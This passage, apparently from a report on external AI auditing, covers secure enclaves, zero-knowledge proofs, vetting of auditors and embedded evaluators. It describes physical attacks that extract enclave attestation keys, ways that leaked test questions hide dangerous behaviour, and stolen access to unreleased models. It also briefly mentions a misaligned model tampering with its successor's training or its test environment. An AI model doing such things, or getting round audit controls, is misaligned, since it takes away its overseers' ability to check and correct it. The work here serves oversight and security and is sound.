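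Auditors have a few named accounts, so a developer can add up their exports much more easily than those of the public. It should do this across everyone in an organisation, and perhaps across all the organisations that audit the same model, because a thief who breaks into two auditors' systems can combine what both exported. But if organisations share an allowance, a wasteful auditor can use up another's share. The total also has to include past exports, because last year's can still reveal something about a successor model that starts from the old weights.

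Logs let the developer check all this afterwards. The developer doesn't have to decide in advance whether a request for an average over 499 texts is suspicious if a program can later notice that it followed a request for 500. But a log helps only if someone examines it, and by then the data has already got out. Brown and colleagues' preferred defence has the same limitation. They hide a 128-bit mark in a layer of the weights to record when and where that copy was running. The mark survived further training on 1.2 million tokens, but they didn't test it against someone trying to remove it. If a developer gave the copy on its audit server its own mark, it could tell whether leaked weights came from there.

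Logging lets the developer see the auditor's test questions and method, and often the suspicion behind them. The developer could then train the model to pass the test, or learn which behaviour the auditor is close to finding. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses the term "clean team" for people who may see confidential information but stay out of competitive decisions. Such a team inside the company could read the logs for signs of theft and keep them from the people who train the model, but the auditor cannot confirm that it does.

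### Whether to believe the answer

An auditor who receives the number 437 must also trust that the server ran the right test on the right model. The server could easily load the wrong checkpoint or read the wrong layer by mistake. Auditors can catch many of these mistakes by running tests whose answers they already know. For example, a probe trained on shuffled labels should score about 50%, and a probe for whether a text contains a question mark should score close to 100%. However, a dishonest developer could recognise such tests and answer them correctly.

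For some claims, the auditor can check a small sample and still be confident about the whole. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) describes a protocol for claims about averages, such as "the model refuses 99% of these requests". Estimating an average to within a margin g takes on the order of 1/g² evaluations. In the protocol, the developer runs these and the auditor checks on the order of 1/g. For a margin of one percentage point, the developer runs roughly 10,000 evaluations and the auditor checks 100, each multiplied by some constant. This saves the most work when people have to grade the answers by hand.

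The auditor still has to run those 100 evaluations independently of the developer. If the test concerns only the model's answers, an ordinary account may be enough, provided it reaches the same model. A probe needs activations, which only the developer's server can produce, so the auditor would need evidence from the machine itself about which program it ran and on which weights.

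## Secure enclaves

An auditor who tests a model through the developer's interface has to show the developer the test, then trust the developer's claim that the server ran it on the right model. A secure enclave can reduce both problems. It is an area of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts, so that even the machine's operator can't read it. The hardware can also sign a statement, called an attestation, identifying the software running inside.

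### The weights and the questions

The developer needs to keep its weights secret, and the auditor needs to keep its test questions secret because they lose much of their value once the developer has seen them. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Max Fenkell of Scale AI explains that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests. Scale had therefore kept the 600 questions in its new chemistry test away from models. It has since tested about 30 frontier models on them, and if it did so through the developers' own interfaces, those developers now have the questions.

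A developer can spoil a test without meaning to, for example by logging an auditor's requests and later training on the logs. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in roughly half of 31 models. The usual protections are contracts and promises not to log requests, but a developer can break them by accident.

Leaked questions distort a safety test as well as a test of ability. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a fraction f of new questions, and the developer's training has corrected its answers to a share m of the auditor's questions without improving its behaviour on others. The auditor then measures

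failure rate = (1 − m) × f

If f is 5% and m is 80%, the auditor measures a 1% failure rate, but people who ask new questions still get a dangerous answer 5% of the time.

The auditor could keep its questions secret by running the model on its own machines, but then the developer would have to hand over the weights. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received an unprotected copy of a frontier model for this purpose. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing arrangements especially neglect the evaluator's privacy. That criticism applies to remote interfaces, which protect the weights but log the questions.

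### From an empty machine to a signed result

Suppose an auditor has 1,000 secret questions and a developer has a secret model. Neither wants to show the other anything except the score.

1. One of them, or a cloud company, starts an enclave on a suitable chip. The chip creates a new random key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave keeps in memory. Someone who reads the memory from outside sees only scrambled data, and the chip destroys the key when the enclave stops.
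2. The enclave loads its software in layers, from the firmware up to the program that will run the test. Before each layer starts, the one below computes its hash, the same kind of fingerprint that can reveal a change to a model's weights. This step is called measurement.
3. The enclave creates a temporary pair of keys. The public key encrypts messages that only the matching private key, which stays in the enclave, can decrypt.
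4. The auditor and the developer each send the enclave a random number. The chip puts this number, the measurements and the enclave's public key into a report, and signs the report with a secret key that only this chip has. The signed report is the attestation.
5. Each of them checks that the chip's manufacturer vouches for the signature, that the report contains the random number just sent, and that the measurements match the software they agreed on.
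6. Each encrypts its secret with the enclave's public key and sends it. The enclave runs the code that both have approved, returns the score and shuts down.

A simple way to combine the measurements into one number is to start with M = 0 and update it for each layer:

new M = hash(old M, hash(next layer))

The final M depends on every layer and their order, so an operator can't load an altered operating system and still produce the expected value.

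The random number stops an operator from replaying an old report. The public key inside the report stops the operator from showing a genuine report from one machine and having the secrets sent to another.

The measurement is useful only if the auditor knows which software produces that value. Reproducible builds make this possible. Normally, compiling the same source code twice can give slightly different files, for example because each file contains the time of compilation. A reproducible build removes such differences, so anyone who compiles the published source code gets exactly the same file and hash. The auditor can do this or rely on somebody else's result, and one honest person who publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution.

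### Who the auditor and developer still have to trust

With a secure enclave, the auditor and the developer don't have to trust each other or the machine's operator with their secrets, but they do have to trust the chip's manufacturer. The manufacturer certifies the keys and supplies firmware that outsiders can't rebuild because the source code is secret. Trask and colleagues say that a cloud company would have to collude with the manufacturer to break the protection. They add that the firmware is the same for every customer, so an operator can't use it to single out one victim.

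They also have to trust the software inside the enclave. An attestation shows which program is running, but not that the program is safe. If the measured software includes a remote login service, an administrator can log in after the measurement and change the code, and the signed report will not show the change. Enclave software therefore leaves out remote login and support for keyboards and screens.

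Each side also wants to keep some of its code secret, because the developer's code for running the model reveals the architecture and the auditor's code for grading answers may reveal its methods. Trask and colleagues let each side black out parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list. These functions are basic operations, such as adding two tables of numbers, that can't send anything over a network. The auditor therefore doesn't need to know what the hidden code computes to be confident that it doesn't send the questions to the developer.

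The approved list doesn't protect the weights in the same way, because hidden grading code that uses only ordinary arithmetic could still return some of the weights instead of a score. The developer therefore has to limit the size of the result here too.

### The 2024 trial with GPT-2

OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for this kind of cooperation, tried the procedure in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and AISI. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the test used public substitutes for the real secrets. GPT-2, an old open model, stood in for Anthropic's model, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for AISI's questions. The test ran on an NVIDIA H100, a graphics processor (GPU) with enclave support, on Microsoft's cloud.

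A researcher wrote the test using mock versions of the secrets, with the same format but invented contents, as OpenMined had proposed for audits in general. Both organisations then read and approved the code, and OpenMined's software, PySyft, ran it in the enclave.

The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 71 seconds, about 4% of the total. People spent the rest writing and approving the test.

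The trial showed that two organisations could agree on a program and run it in a secure enclave. It was a weaker test of security, because a leak would have exposed nothing secret and the researcher could see the model's full architecture. Microsoft's and NVIDIA's services checked the attestation. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) lists OpenMined's work with Anthropic and AISI among the deployments that had brought routine outside scrutiny "within reach". That seems to overstate the result, since the test used only five rows of public data.

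### Attestable Audits and the cost of small enclaves

A year later, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built an enclave system that also shows the public which model passed the audit (*Attestable Audits*, 2025). The enclave hashes the weights, the test code and the questions, signs the hashes together with the result, and publishes the signed record in a public log.

When a customer later uses the model, it runs in another enclave, which starts only if the hash of the model's weights matches the one in the log. The customer can then check that the answer came from the audited model. This catches a developer who provides a different model from the one audited, whether deliberately or by mistake.

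The University of Cambridge team tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, using Amazon's Nitro enclaves. The enclaves ran on ordinary processors (CPUs) without a GPU and had too little memory for the full model, so the team compressed its weights to 4 bits each. They gave the model 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. The table compares the enclave with the same number of CPU cores outside an enclave, and with a GPU running the uncompressed model.

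| | Enclave | CPU without enclave | GPU without enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on a general knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

By the prices Schnabl and colleagues report, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU and 2.2 times as much as the CPU without an enclave, mainly because it needed a larger machine to get the same number of free cores. They put the enclave's cost at 21.7 times that of the GPU, but that is the ratio for the CPU without an enclave ($2.61 against $0.12).

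Most of the slowdown came from the missing GPU. The enclave was about 10% slower than the same cores without one, while the GPU was about 110 times faster than the enclave. An auditor looking for a rare behaviour in 300,000 answers of 100 tokens each would need about 41 hours on the GPU and 189 days in one enclave. The work could be split across more enclaves, and the total bill would still be only about $1,740. Small fixed tests are therefore practical even on this hardware.

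The compression raises a different problem. The system can prove that a small model is a compressed copy of a particular large one, and Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a developer can use this proof to show that an audit of the copy is a valid approximation. But the proof doesn't show how the copy behaves. In their test, the compressed model scored 7.5 points lower on general knowledge than the original, though a shorter context also contributed. The two models' rates of toxic answers were too close to compare, differing by about one answer on 500 prompts.

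### Gemini in an enclave

Google was the first to try the approach with a commercial model. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the pilot on 27 August. The pilot used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models, running on a single H100 in Google's cloud, again with PySyft.

Two organisations tested it separately. AVERI, a nonprofit institute for AI verification, used questions from AILuminate, a safety test by the industry consortium MLCommons that covers subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The questions came from a reserve that no model had processed. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. Google's developers couldn't see either set, and neither tester could see the weights.

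AVERI encrypted the questions, decrypted the model's answers and had its own staff grade them. The design allows for an enclave that returns only summary figures, but this one returned the full answers. This poses little risk when the public can already query the model.

Trask and colleagues report no scores, question counts or running times. They write that the system has less than 5% overhead, but they took this figure from NVIDIA, which makes the chip, and did not measure it. Schnabl and colleagues had guessed that a finished system on GPUs might have a much higher overhead, "as small as 5×", but they hadn't measured it either.

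Trask and colleagues also admit several gaps in the protection:

- Some of Google's code for running Gemini used its own private components. Rewriting these with open ones would have taken too much work, so AVERI could not inspect all the code, and the approved list did not cover it. Google told AVERI, which accepted this.
- Google publishes the operating system's source code and the expected measurements, but outsiders can't rebuild exactly the same file, because each build uses a private signing key.
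- Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

These gaps matter because Google owned both the model and the machines. The usual argument for enclaves is that the cloud company and the chip's manufacturer are unlikely to collude against a customer. Here the cloud company was also the developer that was not supposed to see AVERI's questions, and AVERI relied partly on Google's code and checks to keep them hidden. Isaac and colleagues' statement that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts" is therefore stronger than the technical evidence supports.

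The pilot probably protects well against accidents. Questions that stay in an enclave don't end up in an ordinary log that somebody later uses for training. A developer that wanted to cheat would have to tamper with the system and risk an employee revealing it.

Independent confirmation would matter more here than in most auditing research, because 23 of the paper's 30 authors work at Google or OpenMined, whose products the pilot used. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* also lists Google among PySyft's early funders and supporters. More trials may come from elsewhere, since the US standards institute NIST is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both sides' secrets.

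### What an enclave leaves open

An enclave runs exactly the code that both sides approved, even if they should not have approved it, for example because it returns large numbers of activations. Enclaves therefore need export limits as much as remote interfaces do.

The approval process suits a fixed test much better than open-ended exploration. An auditor can get a set of 1,000 questions approved once, then run it on every new version of the model. An auditor trying to explain an odd result may want to change the program 20 times in a day. At the 2024 trial's pace of 28 minutes per program, that would take more than nine hours, with staff from both organisations on the call throughout. Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review now hold the method back more than computing does.

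The two sides could instead approve a program that passes any question to the model and returns its answer. An auditor could then explore freely, but the developer couldn't see the questions. With a helpful-only model, a thief who took over the auditor's account could ask for help with a cyberattack, and the developer's usual monitoring wouldn't detect it. A monitor inside the enclave could watch for this and stop the session. The auditor would have to agree to the monitor's rules in advance, and the developer would have to let it stop a session without revealing the questions.

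The three pilots put questions to a model and collected its answers. None used activations, gradients or fine-tuning, so the methods for which auditors most want deep access are still untested in enclaves, although nothing in principle prevents their use. After the 2024 trial, Trask and colleagues suggested combining enclaves with NNsight, the library for running experiments on a remote model, so that a researcher could propose a test without seeing the whole architecture.

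Size is another obstacle. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so storing one terabyte of model weights takes at least 13 of them. Schnabl and colleagues wrote in 2025 that GPU enclaves could not span several GPUs. The hardware has since improved, and Google Cloud says that NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs, together with Intel's enclave technology, now support Apple's private AI service on Google's machines. But Trask and colleagues still describe evaluation on clusters of many machines as the next step. Large clusters may also leak information in new ways. An observer who can't read the encrypted messages between GPUs can still see their timing and length, which may reveal something about the model.

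Trask and colleagues also speculate that enclaves could help contain a dangerous model during a test of its hacking skills. They write that if the model changed its own weights or test environment, the measurement would no longer match and the machine would stop. This conflicts with their warning about remote login, which assumes that software can change after the enclave has measured it. To catch such changes, an enclave would need to keep measuring itself during the test, and it would still not stop a model from attacking an outside server through an open connection.

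### Attacks on the hardware

In the autumn of 2025, findings about three attacks weakened the assumption that an operator can't see into an enclave. All three need physical access to the server and use a device that sits between the processor and its memory.

| Attack | Memory it works on | What it exposed |
|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Contents of Intel SGX enclaves, including attestation keys |
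| Battering RAM | DDR4 | The ability to read and change memory inside Intel SGX enclaves |
| TEE.fail | DDR5, the newer type | Attestation keys of Intel's and AMD's current enclaves |

WireTap and TEE.fail came from researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University. Battering RAM came from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham. According to Intel, WireTap only observes the encrypted memory, while Battering RAM interferes with it.

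The passive attacks work because the chip, to keep memory fast, turns the same data in the same memory location into the same encrypted pattern every time. An observer can therefore learn which pattern stands for which value, as long as the data has only a few possible values. Random data resists this, but some steps in a chip's calculations with its secret keys involve values that are easy to guess.

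TEE.fail was the most serious attack for AI audits because it worked on the current technology. The Gemini pilot relied on Intel TDX to protect the host's memory, and TEE.fail extracted keys from TDX machines. The device used in the attack costs less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek. The attacker must also control the machine's operating system, as a dishonest operator already does. The attack takes three minutes according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), or about 15 according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on a forum for Ethereum researchers.

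Someone with an extracted key can sign false reports. According to the forum post, the researchers produced a report with nonsensical measurements, and Intel's checks accepted it at the highest level of trust. The keys also undermine NVIDIA's protection for GPUs, because an attacker can run an AI program without any enclave and still appear to be using one (The Hacker News, 2025).

Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to resist such physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable chips and the Xeon 6 as affected. AMD said it had no plans for a fix. The Hacker News reported no known use of the attack outside research and said software countermeasures would probably be expensive. According to the forum post, Intel can't fix its memory encryption with a microcode update.

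Customers may have thought that enclaves would protect them from physical attacks. Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025), a copy of the Ars Technica report, notes that NVIDIA had claimed protection even against people with physical access, and it quotes an expert who criticises the companies for ruling such attacks out of scope. A customer who buys an enclave because they don't trust the operator has good reason to care whether the operator could physically attack the hardware.

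The location of the machine used for an audit determines whose secret is most at risk. If it is in the developer's data centre, the developer's staff have physical access to it, so the auditor's questions are exposed. If it is on the auditor's premises, the weights are exposed, which is much worse for the developer because weights are harder to replace than questions. A third company's data centre protects both secrets better, as long as neither side can bribe its staff.

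Keeping the real enclave in a secure location isn't enough, though, because an attacker could extract a key from one server and use it to make another computer look like an enclave. A dishonest auditor might do this to persuade a developer to send its weights to a fake enclave. To prevent this, the developer can accept attestation reports only from specific chips that it knows are in a guarded building. The attestation shows which chip signed the report, but guards and cameras are still needed to protect the chip from tampering.

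Some attacks on enclaves don't require physical access to the machine. Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, lists several software attacks from 2023 and 2024, including one called HyperTheft that recovered model weights by watching patterns in encrypted memory. The flaws behind software attacks are usually easier to fix than those behind physical ones. An auditor can refuse any report from a machine with outdated software, because the report includes version numbers that the operator can't change without the chip's keys.

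Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on enclaves from several manufacturers, so that people can choose which attestation to believe. They concede that this puts the secrets at greater risk, because one broken enclave is enough to leak them. Suppose that attackers can break each of k systems with probability q, independently of the others. Then

chance that every attestation is false = q^k

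chance that at least one system leaks = 1 − (1 − q)^k

If three systems each have an independent 10% chance of being compromised, the chance that all three attestations are false is 0.1%, but the chance of a leak rises from 10% with one system to 27%. The extra systems make sense for an open model with a public test, where only the result needs protection, but not for a secret model, because they make a leak more likely.

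### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof gives the same kind of assurance about a result without special hardware. It is a mathematical method for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The developer first publishes a hash C of its weights. Later, for a question x and an answer y, it proves the statement

"I know weights W such that hash(W) = C, and the model with weights W gives the answer y to x."

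The auditor can check the proof without seeing W. A developer that used a different model would have only a negligible chance of producing a valid proof. If the model picks its words at random, the auditor and developer must also fix the random numbers in advance. Otherwise, the developer could generate many answers and keep the best one.

Zero-knowledge proofs protect the weights and confirm the result, but they do not keep the auditor's questions secret, because the developer has to run the model on each question to produce the proof. Other cryptographic methods, such as homomorphic encryption, compute directly on encrypted data and could hide the questions as well, but they also add a lot of computation.

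| | Remote interface | Enclave | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hides the weights from the auditor | Yes, if outputs are limited | Yes, if outputs are limited | Yes, if outputs are limited |
| Hides the questions from the developer | No | Yes | No |
| Proves which weights gave the answer | No | Yes, if the enclave hashes them | Yes |
| What the auditor has to trust | The developer | The chip's manufacturer, the software and whoever guards the machine | The mathematics and the program that checks the proof |
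| Extra cost | Little | Under 5% on a GPU, by NVIDIA's figure; 2.2 times on a CPU in 2025 | Orders of magnitude |

The main drawback is that proofs are slow. Schnabl and colleagues describe a 2024 system for proving test results as "orders of magnitude slower" than other approaches. If it is 100 times slower than their own enclave, the developer would need about 90 minutes to prove one 100-token answer. Both the comparison and the system are now old, and faster methods may exist, but proofs would have to become much faster before anyone could prove every answer in a large test.

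An auditor may not need a proof of every answer. The developer could publish a hash of its answers to 10,000 questions, and the auditor could then ask for proofs of 300 answers chosen at random. The developer couldn't change its answers after learning which ones the auditor picked, because they would no longer match the hash. If the developer had faked 1% of the answers, the auditor would have a 95% chance of picking at least one fake (1 − 0.99^300). At 90 minutes each, the 300 proofs would take one machine about 19 days, or less time if several machines shared the work.

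## Vetting auditors, and auditors who work inside the company

Developers mostly rely on vetting to guard against an auditor who asks a helpful-only model for malicious software, or one who remembers how the developer trains its models and later works for a rival. Export caps, which can stop auditors from taking the weights, and enclaves, which can stop developers from reading auditors' questions, do little about either risk.

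Suppose a biosecurity group with eight staff wants to know how much a helpful-only model could help an amateur with a dangerous experiment. The group applies as an organisation and names the three people who will do the work. It states its question, the version of the model it needs and the time the work will take. The developer verifies the three people's identities, reads what they have published, and asks who funds the group and whether it works for a competitor. The developer should also check how the group protects its accounts and files. Hurel and colleagues recommend a mandatory assessment of an evaluator's security before granting any access.

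If the developer agrees, it grants only as much access as the question requires, perhaps three named accounts on one version of the model, 20,000 answers and four weeks. The server logs each session, and someone checks the logs for requests that don't fit the stated question. At the end, the accounts close automatically and the group destroys the transcripts it no longer needs. The group also tells the developer about anything dangerous before publishing.

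Stolen accounts may be a bigger problem than impostors who apply, although the initial checks get most of the attention. In an invented example, 10,000 people apply to a large scheme and 10 of them are criminals or spies. Screening that stops nine of the ten and wrongly rejects 5% of everyone else admits one impostor and about 9,490 honest people. If thieves then take over one honest account in 200 each year, they get about 47 accounts. The pattern holds whenever impostors are rare and account theft is not. The screening also rejects about 500 honest applicants, who would want some way to object.

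### The schemes developers run

Cybersecurity has the most formal schemes, because defenders need much the same abilities from a model as attackers do. OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Hurel and colleagues describe it as a vetting system that gives security researchers more permissive versions of OpenAI's models, and note that it covers no other kind of testing. Anthropic has a similar Cyber Verification Program, according to a comment under *Model access for third-parties*, a mid-2026 forum post about the gap between insiders' and outsiders' access.

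Anthropic chose who could use its strongest hacking models. It first limited Mythos Preview to a handful of companies, to help them strengthen their own defences (TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We’re investigating'*). Mboizi (2026, *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 for Security Audits*) reports that in August the company opened Mythos 5 to more corporate security teams, which can scan software for weaknesses with safeguards in place and a person reviewing the results.

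These schemes suit people who want to use a model rather than auditors who want to study one. An auditor testing whether a model would sabotage safety research, for example, has no software to defend. One researcher commenting on the forum post wrote that cyber safeguards had become "a huge issue" for work on keeping AI agents under control, and another commenter knew of no programme that would lift the filters on AI research. Auditors got access to unfiltered models through private agreements. METR has stated that OpenAI gave it GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards before release. According to the same forum discussion, Apollo Research did not have access to a version of Claude Fable without its strict filters on AI research.

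Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing for evaluators. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions, which they may dispute in public. Those in the top tier also get access like an employee's. In October METR was the only evaluator in the top tier. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, was in the lowest, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. The tighter terms are defensible on security grounds because a leak on this subject might do the most damage, but they also mean that the public can read only what Anthropic allows SecureBio to publish about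 biological weapons.

Programmes for independent researchers are older and less strict. One commenter recalls that around 2023, outsiders could get GPT-4's base model, which lacks the later training that makes a model a useful assistant, by sending a Slack message. Commenters also say that developers never shared helpful-only models so freely, and that access to unreleased models may now need government approval.

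Outsiders struggle to compare these schemes, partly because participants don't always disclose what access they have. Commenters disagreed about whether they should. Some argued that announcing special access attracts hackers who want the auditor's keys and leads other organisations to ask the developer for the same access. Others replied that a developer can easily ignore such requests, and that if auditors stay silent, the public can't tell what access they lack. The security argument seems weak for well-known evaluators such as METR and AISI, since a capable attacker will already assume they have something worth stealing.

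### Who is responsible for which control

Hurel and colleagues list controls for seven of the risks they identify, after three workshops and consultations involving 39 experts. They divide the controls into technical, procedural and contractual ones and say who is responsible for each. The table condenses their list.

| Risk | Developer's responsibility | Shared responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Enclaves; environments that allow no export; watermarked outputs | Screening of staff; session logs and their review; rules for storing transcripts; destruction of data |
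| Capability reconstruction | Interfaces limited to the agreed task; access only for those who need it; review of query patterns | Ban on collecting outputs for distillation; non-compete clauses |
| Jailbreak | Isolated fine-tuning | Time limits on testing; coordinated disclosure |
| Weaponisation | Access graded by clearance or purpose | Vetting; duty to report dangerous abilities within a set number of hours; legal protection for good-faith research |
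| Accidental exposure | Enclaves; secure places to handle data | Security training; a procedure for unexpected discoveries; notice of incidents |
| Stolen credentials | Login with more than one factor; hardware keys; the fewest privileges that suffice | Monitoring for unusual use; assessment of the auditor's security; notice of breaches |
| Access that outlives the audit | Credentials that expire automatically | Regular checks; a checklist for departures; search for dormant accounts |

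(A hardware key is a small device that a person must have in hand to log in, so a stolen password is not enough.)

The original list makes the developer alone responsible in eight of its 21 places, and the developer and auditor jointly responsible in the other 13. It is odd that the auditor is never solely responsible, particularly for breach notices, because if someone steals the auditor's laptop, only the auditor knows. A contract that makes both sides responsible for a notice should at least specify who sends it and how soon.

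The list also omits model manipulation, although Hurel and colleagues rate permission to change a model as the riskiest kind of access. Isolated fine-tuning addresses part of this risk. Separate copies for auditors and a hash of the public model would address most of the rest.

Making credentials expire is one of the easiest security controls to adopt. A credential stolen at a random moment in its life will work for half that life on average, provided the thief can't renew it. A credential that lasts a year therefore gives the thief about six months of access, and one that lasts a day gives about 12 hours. But many systems pair a short-lived credential with a longer-lived "refresh token" that fetches new ones, so a thief who steals the refresh token can keep getting access. In August 2025 Google reported that attackers had stolen such tokens from Drift, a chatbot that companies connect to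 their customer databases. The attackers took large volumes of customer data and searched it for more passwords and keys. A developer that issues daily credentials to auditors needs to limit the refresh tokens too.

### How approved outsiders have lost control of access

In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of LLaMA, its new language model, to outside researchers it had approved. Before long the full model was on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Two US senators complained to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that the company had not restricted access to the model. Hurel and colleagues class the case as accidental exposure, which is fair to Meta, but whoever put the files on BitTorrent presumably did so deliberately.

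Better screening could have made each recipient less likely to leak the weights, but each approval added another person who could leak them. If 500 people each have a 1-in-500 chance of leaking a file, the chance of at least one leak is 63% (1 − 0.998^500). Meta also could not withdraw copies already on other people's computers. With hosted access, a developer can close a leaked account, but only if it finds out about the leak.

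The April 2026 reports about Claude Mythos Preview concern hosted access. Bloomberg, as summarised by TechRadar, cited documents and a person familiar with the matter in reporting that a group of people interested in unreleased models was regularly using Mythos without permission and had previously reached other unreleased Anthropic models. One member had legitimate permission to use Anthropic's models for evaluation work for a contractor. The group worked out where Anthropic hosted Mythos with help from information exposed in a data breach at Mercor, which recruits people to give feedback on AI models. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces the breach to a compromised open-source tool and reports that about four terabytes were stolen.

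Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating and said it had no evidence that the access went beyond the vendor's environment, so the case is well reported but not officially confirmed. If the reports are right, vetting the contractor's worker would not have helped much, because the worker had a genuine job and a genuine account. The account should not have had access to a model that the job didn't involve. Hardware keys would have made it harder to share access with people elsewhere. Monitoring might not have caught the group quickly, because the group reportedly gave the model only simple tasks such as building websites.

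The best-confirmed security incidents at an evaluator are two that METR disclosed itself. In one, attackers stole a METR key for using public models, and in the other, attackers systematically probed its publicly accessible systems (METR's *Updates*). METR believes that no sensitive information was reached. The stolen key added almost no risk, because anyone can buy access to public models. Theft of a key to a helpful-only model would have been far more serious. The disclosure doesn't show that METR's security is worse than that of other evaluators, who may have had incidents they didn't announce.

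Access that nobody revokes is harder to document because it has no visible effect until someone uses it. A developer often can't tell when a member of an auditor's staff changes jobs, and the auditor may forget to mention it. Hurel and colleagues consider access to the computing infrastructure the hardest kind to detect and revoke, which is a reason to give auditors accounts on an interface rather than access to the machines behind it.

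### Moving the auditor into the building

If an auditor's laptops and accounts are the weak point, the developer can provide laptops and accounts of its own. An embedded evaluator works in the developer's offices, using its equipment and internal systems, but is employed by an outside organisation. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the pace of AI progress and made embedded evaluators the first step of his plan. Sam Altman pledged the same day that OpenAI would have them too.

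The companies then had to agree on terms. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they were concerned about trade secrets. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and that assessments disclose any redactions or limits on access. The next day Anthropic announced its agreement with METR.

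Six METR employees now have desks at Anthropic, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment. Anthropic withholds model architecture because it worries that evaluators who also work for other companies could leak it, but says it will generally try to share details, after an internal review, when a question of risk depends on them. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices.

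A remote auditor mostly gets answers to the questions it thinks to ask. When METR reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report said about automated AI research, it had a version of the report that included five passages the public couldn't see, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions (METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*). This was enough for METR to judge the argument. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a survey about how people used the models was too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk.

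A reviewer who works from documents can't easily investigate something the documents don't mention. For instance, an engineer might mention over lunch that Anthropic accidentally trained on its models' chain of thought, and an embedded evaluator could then look up which training runs this affected.

Insiders can also study models before the developer has finished them. Apollo Research argues that tests of a final model could not have caught the July attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo also worries that a misaligned model could do damage inside the company before release, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. Only someone who can see how the company uses its own models could look for that.

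Embedding also has a security advantage, because documents and activations stay on machines that the developer controls, and a thief who breaks into the auditor's own systems finds much less. A handful of auditors adds little to the number of people who already have such access. A commenter on the forum post estimates that a developer can probably give access to one outsider for every five employees who have it without much extra risk. This assumes that outsiders are about as trustworthy as employees. The commenter also expects outside access to become easier to provide, because developers will want their internal systems to stay safe even if an attacker takes over an employee's account.

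The auditors' memories are harder to secure, especially as METR has agreed to work inside OpenAI as well. METR's team at Anthropic works separately, and even METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work. OpenAI's 16 November announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, lists conflict disclosures and cool-off periods among its protocols.

### OpenAI's narrower version

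OpenAI's first agreements are with METR, Apollo, Goodfire and the nonprofit research lab Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces that six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests, beginning in early December. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* gives further terms for Apollo. The table compares these pilots with METR's arrangement at Anthropic.

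| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the team can see | Internal systems, about as much as the company's risk teams | Code, datasets, training results and checkpoints, for agreed claims, models and periods | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected tests and many transcripts |
| What the developer holds back | Customer data, legally privileged material, architecture | Anything it withholds as infeasible to provide, insecure or its intellectual property | Anything it declines when Transluce asks for more |
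| Contact with employees | Staff encouraged to share information | Employees whom OpenAI has authorised | Researchers who can provide context |
| Limits on publication | Redactions in narrow categories | Redactions of confidential information; special rules for what employees say | Redactions of non-public information; no results on internal-only models |

Apollo's rules limit what it can publish from conversations. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week in June, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for instance from system records. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, terms quoted by Mowshowitz allow Apollo to say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that some information was missing, but not that it concerned a monitor.

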